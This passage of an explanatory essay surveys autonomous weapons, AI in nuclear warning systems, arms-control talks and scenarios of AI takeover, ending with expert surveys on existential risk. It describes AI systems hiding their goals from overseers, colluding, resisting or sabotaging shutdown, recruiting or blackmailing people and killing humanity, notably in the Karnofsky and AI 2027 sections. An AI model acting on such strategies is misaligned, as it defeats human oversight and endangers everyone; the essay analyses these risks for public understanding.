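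The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts monitoring the country's arms embargo reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar the previous year. It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, as an example. The panel said the weapons' users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

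Many news reports called this the first killing by an autonomous robot, but the panel didn't go that far. It didn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 acting alone, or explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. The manufacturer, STM, said its drone couldn't select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an obvious interest in denying it, and its earlier marketing had advertised the drone's autonomy. The panel's account is decent evidence that someone deployed a drone with an autonomous mode in war, but weak evidence that the drone chose whom to attack.

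The war in Ukraine has produced far more drones and far more claims about them. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in a March 2025 report that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army needs roughly a quarter as many drones per hit. This gives armies a strong incentive to automate the last stretch of flight, but not, by itself, a reason to automate the choice of target. Both sides also get round jamming by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the operator in control until impact.

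In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had a drone that could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out attacks on its own, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both claims come from interested parties, since Saker sells drones and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Even a drone that can attack on its own may be under a pilot's control most of the time.

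By late 2026 the situation had changed less than the pace of drone production might suggest. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners for a ban described independent strikes by armed drones only in "select instances", without a widespread rollout. Their estimate is easier to believe because a dramatic example would help their cause, although the estimate would not include secret use.

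### Rare targets and false alarms

Any of the weapons above could kill the wrong people without having a will of its own. Even a very accurate recogniser, the software that sorts targets from everything else, can cause such deaths if it is used in the wrong place.

Suppose a recogniser is right 99 per cent of the time, for targets and harmless objects alike, and that one object in every 1,000 is a real target. A drone surveys 100,000 objects. Among them are 100 targets, and the recogniser correctly raises the alarm for 99. It also raises the alarm for 1 per cent of the other 99,900 objects, which is 999 tractors, buses and sheds. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are correct:

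0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Only about 9 per cent of the alarms are correct. A weapon that attacked at every alarm would hit about ten harmless objects for each real target, and its maker could still truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on where people send the weapon. If one object in ten is a target, about 92 per cent of alarms are correct, and if half the objects are targets, the figure rises to 99 per cent. An operator who launches a drone over a column of tanks rather than a town has already excluded most harmless objects. For 90 per cent of alarms to be correct in the original example, the recogniser could mistake only about one harmless object in 9,000 for a target, instead of one in 100.

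If a person independently checked every alarm and was also right 99 per cent of the time, the share of correct attacks would rise from 9 to about 91 per cent. But people who trust a machine tend to repeat its errors, and 20 seconds leaves little time to look for them.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the Tornado's case, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to overrule it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missile attacks. With more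 than 4,000 friendly flights for each of those attacks, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone on the same side.

Ordinary error rates also don't include errors that someone causes deliberately. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how eight American marines tested a detection system that engineers had spent days training to spot people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two moved forward under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, because it had learned to recognise marines walking. An enemy could also make something harmless look like a target. In 2017, MIT students 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern that made an image recogniser classify it as a rifle from almost every angle.

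### Hijacked weapons and runaway exchanges

Hackers are a more direct danger, as the security flaws in commercial humanoids showed. They can take control of a weapon even if its password is strong. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas took control of a small civilian helicopter drone by broadcasting false GPS signals, which made it misjudge its position. Military receivers are harder to deceive, but Russia and Ukraine both constantly jam and falsify navigation signals.

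An autonomous drone that receives no radio signals after launch gives hackers one less way in, but its owner can't call it back if a hacker got into the software earlier or if the target turns out to be a school. And because armies copy the same software onto thousands of machines, one flaw can affect all of them on the same day, whereas human soldiers don't usually all make the same mistake at once.

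Escalation is harder to test, since it takes two sides. The biologist Michael Eisen found a harmless example in 2011, when a book about flies was listed on Amazon for more than $23 million. One bookseller's pricing program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. The competitor's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, probably because the competitor didn't have the book and would have to buy a copy. Each rule made sense by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent per round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 rounds.

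Two armies could get into a similar spiral if each had programmed its drones to answer an attack with a slightly bigger one. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges now suspend trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no one has the authority over both armies to suspend a war in the same way. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game whose human players had to imagine the machines, so it illustrates the danger but can't show how likely it is.

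### AI and nuclear weapons

Skynet does most of its killing with nuclear missiles. No government has said that it lets software launch them. The closest known system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union brought into service in 1985 and which Western writers call the Dead Hand. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it was designed to give a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but decided against it.

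A warning system could cause a nuclear war without controlling any missiles. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right, as the system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Three years earlier, a faulty 46-cent computer chip had made American screens show an incoming attack.

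The ratio of false alarms to real ones is much more extreme for nuclear attacks than for drones. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that every such warning so far has been false. Petrov allowed for this when he asked whether the reported attack made sense. A modern AI system might be better than the 1983 satellites at telling sunlight from rockets, which would improve safety. But its designers would have no data from real nuclear attacks to train or test it on, and officers might find it harder to doubt a system that had long been right about everything else.

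In a February 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. It would be a mistake to treat that figure as a forecast, because the models had good evidence that nobody would die and the simulation offered them many ways to escalate their threats. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of asking such models for advice in a real crisis, which is a much more likely use than letting them launch nuclear weapons.

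The United States promised in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the White House put this in a written statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as calling the agreement "a good place to start" and reports that he said it didn't come from a fear that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons.

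The agreement covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the software leaders rely on to detect an attack. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a convincing false warning may make a terrible decision even with full control over it.

### Would robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers?

The laws of war require fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. They also prohibit attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage. The roboticist Ron Arkin thinks machines could eventually follow these rules better than people do.

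His case starts with how badly people do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Arkin argued that a robot wouldn't want revenge for a dead friend. It could also afford to wait. A frightened soldier who isn't sure whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first to stay alive, whereas an army can accept losing a robot that holds its fire. (This assumes a robot with no reason to protect itself, which is harder to guarantee in a machine that plans ahead to complete its mission.)

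Arkin also designed a safeguard that he called an "ethical governor", a separate piece of software between the robot's planning system and its weapon. It works roughly like this:

1. The planning system proposes an attack.
2. The governor checks the proposal against a list of prohibitions. If the attack breaks any of them, the robot doesn't fire.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders require this attack. If they don't, the robot doesn't fire.
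4. It estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and aiming point. It picks the least harmful option that would still do the job, or blocks the attack if none is acceptable.

Unlike Asimov's first law, this permits killing, but only after the proposal has passed every test. Arkin tried it in a simulation of a real case from 2006. An American drone crew had found about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan but held fire because the fighters were in a cemetery. The governor also blocked the attack.

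In that example, the governor only had to apply a rule against attacking cemeteries, which is easy to program because cemeteries are on maps. Somebody had already entered into the software that the people there were Taliban. The test would have been much harder if the governor had needed to distinguish fighters from grieving relatives.

Sharkey's main objection, in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), was that robots lack the sensors and the situational understanding to tell fighters from civilians. Better sensors would solve only part of the problem, because the law defines a civilian as anyone who isn't a combatant, and a programmer can't turn that into a description for a camera to match. It is also illegal to target a fighter who is wounded or surrendering, though he may still be in uniform and holding a rifle. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against military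 advantage, and there is no unit in which to compare dead children with a captured bridge. A court can't punish a robot, and Sharkey thought that people have to make this judgement and answer for it.

Arkin has conceded much of this. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined missions, such as finding a sniper or clearing a building, and he supported a moratorium until they could meet the standard. He rejected a permanent ban because it would give up the chance to save civilians. He and Sharkey seem to disagree mostly about the standard for judging a robot. Sharkey uses what the law requires, so a robot that can't recognise surrender fails. Arkin thinks a flawed robot might still do better than a tired nineteen-year-old soldier who has just seen a friend die. Nobody has yet published a test of a robot against soldiers in realistic conditions, so Arkin's claim remains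 unproven. Progress in AI since 2012 has weakened Sharkey's argument about perception, but not his argument about responsibility.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, worries about what would happen even if Arkin's robots worked. In a 2015 open letter that he helped to organise, thousands of AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They wrote that the weapons would be cheap, need no rare materials, and end up with terrorists and dictators. Walsh argues that a general who wants a massacre today has to persuade many soldiers to take part, some of whom may refuse, but with autonomous weapons might need only a handful of programmers. He also points out that nobody knows how to stop an owner or a hacker from removing the ethical software.

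One objection to a treaty is that people who would remove the ethical software would ignore a treaty too. Walsh answers by comparing autonomous weapons with chemical ones. The chemical weapons ban hasn't stopped every attack, but arms companies don't sell nerve gas, which makes it much harder to get. The comparison isn't perfect, since a delivery drone has most of the parts of one that kills. But Walsh does identify a weakness in Arkin's case, which assumes that the army using the robot wants to obey the law. Arkin's governor would not protect against the danger Hibbard raised in 2010 of a dictator whose robot army obeys him.

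### What the rules allow

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the circumstances, and the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use, along with realistic testing and a legal review. Systems like Phalanx, which defend a ship or a base under human supervision, don't need the senior approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for others in cases of urgent military need.

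Companies that supply AI to the Pentagon have tried to set stricter limits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in February 2025.

A bigger dispute followed a year later, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove vital to national defence, but that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier couldn't dictate how the military used what it bought. On 27 February 2026 President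 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. By April, a judge in California had temporarily blocked the measures against it, while an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend a related one.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The contract, which cites Directive 3000.09, bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack, so this clause may prohibit less than it appears to. OpenAI has also argued that its models are unsuitable for weapons that must work without a connection, because they run only on remote servers. This may be the stronger limit for now, although a later contract could change it.

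No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and most want new rules. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution supporting further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a compromise that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and restrict where and for how long others may operate. Such a treaty would probably still allow Phalanx, but it would ban a Kargu-2 that hunts soldiers autonomously.

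António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before a week of talks in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting formal negotiations, but the meeting agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Max Tegmark, the MIT researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed just to talk for a fourteenth year.

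Accounts differ on who was responsible for the weak outcome. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States. Both can be true, because the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. One objection is enough to stop a treaty, and a second country that opposes it can let the first take the blame. Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention, as others did with landmines, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably stay away.

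That same week, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions by "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first referring to "any military decisions", then saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first commitment would rule out Phalanx's automatic mode, while the second would allow a drone to choose and kill a soldier by itself, because one death is not a major military action.

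The written record doesn't settle which version is right. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi wanted to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), includes Trump's wish to cooperate on super intelligence but doesn't mention weapons either. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how human control would work. The Lima agreement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

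An earlier, less dramatic agreement may prove more useful. In September 2026, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the channel covers weapons, an officer whose drones had attacked the wrong ship could call the other side to explain before that side's machines or generals responded.

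## Could AI threaten humanity without a robot army?

Many of the people most worried about AI do not expect a war with robots. An open attack would alert people while they could still cut the power and stop the factories. An AI could get much further by working quietly through computer networks and the people it deals with. In these scenarios robots matter mainly as workers, because an AI that got rid of people would need something else to do their work.

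Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) that AI could threaten humanity without a robot army. He asked readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argued that they would be alarming even though none of them could fire a gun on Earth. Karnofsky compared the outcome he feared to the Terminator films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win".

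### Extinction, mass death and loss of power

Humanity could lose its power without anyone dying, or billions of people could die in a disaster from which the survivors recover. Neither is extinction, but a permanent loss of power still counts as an existential risk.

Public warnings often fail to distinguish between these outcomes. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if they did. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him in an article about extinction, but he expected only the loss of control, and the mass death he called possible would fall short of extinction. Estimates of the probability of "doom" also mix different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that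 some experts mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

People stretch evidence in the same way. A language model sabotaging its own shutdown is some evidence about whether people can control AI, but not about whether a machine could kill everybody. A calculation that nuclear war would leave survivors is a reason to worry less about extinction, but a machine might still rule those survivors.

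### Networks, money and recruited people

Karnofsky argued that AI could threaten humanity even if it were no more intelligent than people. He assumed that around 2036 someone builds a system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. By his estimate, the hardware that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

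The number of copies depends on how much more computation it takes to train the system than to run it. If developers learned to train the same system with a tenth of the computation, and running it took as much as before, the training hardware could run a tenth as many copies, which would still be tens of millions.

Karnofsky thought the AIs would avoid giving people a reason to switch off their servers until they had servers that people could not easily reach. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property for them, or use a company's own computers while appearing to work for the company. He compared them to rebels who avoid doomed attacks on a government and wait until they can act together.

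He deliberately left aside why the AIs would want any of this, and supposed that "for some weird reason" people kept building systems that conspired against them. A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could win. Karnofsky replied that a balance of power protects people only if some of the AIs take their side. I think he is right, but his argument then depends heavily on AIs from rival companies cooperating, as does Dyer's story of the robot factory. The evidence on whether AIs would cooperate is thin and mixed so far. Anthropic found no cooperation between copies of its models in the break-ins of 2026, but in another study that year, models protected other models from being shut down.

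Those break-ins demonstrated only one part of this route, since the models did not build up money or recruit helpers.

Hired people could also do the repairs that robots still do badly. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described an intermediate step towards a robot economy in which superintelligent AIs coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. An AI can use human workers only while it keeps people alive. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes power in one country with human help, builds a large robot workforce there, and only then attacks everyone else.

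### The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo and four co-authors worked out a much more detailed story in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings. The one in which humanity dies out goes roughly like this:

1. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its AI research. One of its models, Agent-4, develops goals that OpenBrain did not intend.
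2. The safety team finds signs of this, and someone leaks its memo. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.
3. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they come to depend on it.
4. Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries let AI run special industrial zones, which by the end of 2028 produce a million robots a month.
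5. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty. A single new AI replaces them both, supposedly for everyone's benefit, but it actually serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it.
6. In mid-2030 people are in the way of further expansion, and the AI releases biological weapons. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

Skynet attacks as soon as its operators try to switch it off, but this AI waits to attack until nobody can stop it. By then the robots have spent two years building factories, and killing people is a small part of their work. A co-author told Lawfare that the AIs' real goals become clear only once "they've been put in charge of everything".

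Kokotajlo and his co-authors avoided giving the AI hypnotic powers of persuasion. They thought the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the political steps easier to believe than the manufacturing. The story's million robots a month would amount to 12 million a year, ten times as many as the humanoids Bank of America forecasts for 2030, although the story's robots come in many shapes. Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite the car factories that switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War as a precedent.

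The committee's vote may matter more than the robots. People in the story have a warning and the means to act on it, but the evidence is inconclusive and they fear losing a race. In the other ending, they slow down and stay in control. The danger in *AI 2027* therefore comes from human rivalry as much as from the machine. AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), makes the race even closer, with two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain.

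AI 2027 compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go. The title refers to the year its authors considered most likely for human-level AI when they published it, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Finding one step unbelievable is a good reason to doubt this story, but not necessarily its ending, since the authors explored many other branches.

### Killed by indifference

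Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the exact way AI might threaten humanity hardly matters. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't precisely choose the goals of the AI systems they train, so a superintelligence would probably want something nobody asked for. More energy and raw materials would help it get more of whatever it wanted, and the nearest supply is where people live. They expect humanity to lose the resulting conflict.

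In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to builders who put a skyscraper where there was an ant heap: "we're not trying to kill the ants". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that a smarter-than-human AI uses up the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. They add that the book's title doesn't claim complete certainty. They mean it as a warning, like one shouted at a friend about to drink poison.

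This argument is difficult to refute by showing that a particular plan would fail, because a more intelligent opponent could choose a different one. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting a single move. However, that confidence comes from a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and there is no such record for superintelligence. A grandmaster also doesn't need to obtain materials or build anything to win, whereas an AI might. Intelligence helps less when the next step is to wait for a factory to be built or an experiment to finish, and how much less is one of the main disagreements between Yudkowsky and his critics.

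People also differ from the ants because they design AI and can refuse to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since they want people to refuse to build superintelligence at all.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could threaten humanity without an attack or a plot. Kulveit and colleagues think governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but also, less visibly, because these institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep many of their subjects fed, educated and reasonably cooperative.

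If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, that reason would weaken. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less need to please its citizens. Those companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on automation. If they succeeded, they would become richer and find it easier to lobby again.

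Kulveit and colleagues see a similar protection in culture, where an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it. If AI systems wrote and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Labour now receives about 60 per cent of American national income. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while that share falls to 6 per cent. Total wages would be unchanged, and workers could buy as much as before of anything whose price hadn't changed. But if AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, the same wages would buy only a tenth as much of either. People could become unable to afford food even as the economy grew.

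This account resembles those of Čapek's Busman and of Mottram, who told the 2009 poll that people would slowly replace themselves with machines. It requires less from AI than the other routes do. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, so solving the problem of hostile goals would not be enough. There would also be no single system to switch off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many AI systems involved and no single defining event. Protection would therefore have to come largely from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

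The weak point is the assumption that people would let it continue. They would still have votes for much of the process, and they could tax AI profits or own a share of them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that growing economic power would undermine politics before politics could restrain it. Oil-producing countries are an imperfect comparison, since their governments can also manage without taxing most of their citizens. Some are harsh dictatorships, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

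| Route | Goal the AI needs | What people contribute | Use of robots | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Overpowering people, together with other AIs | Servers, money and some willing helpers | Weapons, once the AIs are secure | Everyone dead, enslaved or confined |
| *AI 2027* | Growth and security for itself | Trust, factories and weapons | Mostly construction | Extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost anything that takes resources | A superintelligence | Whatever it finds useful | Extinction |
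| Kulveit and colleagues | None of its own | Their jobs and decisions | Cheap labour | Loss of power, perhaps extinction |

### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI could cause human extinction. They did not ask whether it would try. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, too adaptable and too widely scattered. Vermeer summarised the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

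An AI probably could not wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons alone. Vermeer's team thought that even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team did consider engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though a very difficult one. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. Communities would also isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the AI would need some other way to reach them.

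Vermeer's team found that ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and last for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise that much production without international monitors noticing or anyone stopping it.

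An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people

Vermeer concluded that causing human extinction would be immensely hard, but that it was "not absurd" to think AI could do it. He also thought someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

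The last requirement is close to Singer's condition that a robot army maintain itself, which robots were far from meeting in late 2026. The requirement for an objective is easier to dispute. It makes sense for a deliberate campaign, but Yudkowsky's builders have no goal involving ants. An AI that covered the farmland with solar panels could starve people without aiming to, and nobody in Kulveit's scenario aims at extinction either.

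Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to reduce such risks, raised a different objection a month later. It argued that an AI already in control wouldn't need to kill everyone in one sudden disaster. The AI could hunt down isolated communities gradually, and past genocides show that a ruling power can destroy a population even with simple technology. This seems right, and it makes the fact that people are scattered less reassuring. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control, a step RAND did not examine. The study is good evidence that sudden extinction would be difficult, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI could take power.

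### How much time would people have?

Nobody has demonstrated a complete path from today's AI to any of these endings. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI purely hypothetical and contrasts it with the real possibility of mass death from people misusing AI. It also argues that plans based on such distant forecasts are impractical, because the unknowns multiply the further ahead we look. The science fiction author Ted Chiang goes further in Stone's (2025) *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, saying he doesn't find the argument "plausible in the slightest".

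Yoshua Bengio replied in the same article that people "can't put our head in the sand" just because the scenario seems improbable. He also doubted that misuse and rogue AI were so separate. An AI trained in virology could help a terrorist start a pandemic, and in theory an AI could come up with the same idea by itself. No one could demonstrate the whole scenario without causing the disaster, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence about the individual steps. So far, there is much better evidence that AI can break into computers than that it can run a mine.

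Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more developed sceptical case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI will transform society but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which will be more slowly than AI improves. AI might discover drugs very quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

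This objection applies well to *AI 2027*, where an economy of factories appears within months. The story includes special zones, where governments waive the usual rules, to get round this kind of delay. The objection is weaker against an AI that breaks into computers, because it doesn't need organisations to adopt it first. Slow adoption would mostly just delay gradual disempowerment. Voters would have more elections in which to respond, but the people in that scenario give up their power slowly anyway.

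oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, answered an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that had compared AI to electricity and the internet. She thought people liked the comparison mainly because they wanted it to be true, and that it understated how different AI might be. Much depends on whether a superintelligence would have to work through existing organisations or could build its own. Kapoor and colleagues do not rule out AI that automates AI research, and part of their plan is to look for early signs of it.

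They also want society to become better at withstanding harm from AI, a defence they consider the most neglected. Vermeer's recommendations fit this aim. He suggested reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would help even if no AI ever turned on anyone. These measures would do little against gradual disempowerment. To guard against that, people would have to protect their incomes and votes while they still had enough influence to do so.

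## What do large surveys of AI researchers and forecasters say?

The large surveys of AI researchers and forecasters have questions about human extinction, disempowerment or mass death from AI, but none about whether robots will turn on people. In the best-known result, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad, so at least half of respondents gave 5 per cent or more. Some may have imagined killer robots, and others an engineered virus or the slow loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A researcher who expected events to follow *The Terminator* exactly should give a low number, because the human survivors win in the film.

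### Polls before ChatGPT

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe an early survey that tried to quantify the danger. They sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18 per cent to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

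That average depended a great deal on whom Müller and Bostrom had asked:

| Group | Replies | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 6% |

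The conference groups sent 115 of the 170 replies. The other 55 people averaged only about 7 per cent. Most people at the artificial general intelligence conferences did technical work, so the gap wasn't simply between engineers and philosophers. They had chosen to study human-level AI when most of the field avoided the subject, so they very likely took it, including its dangers, more seriously.

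Müller and Bostrom also mention a much older poll. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists directly about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered that question, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Later pollsters have asked for percentages instead, but researchers still disagree about as widely.

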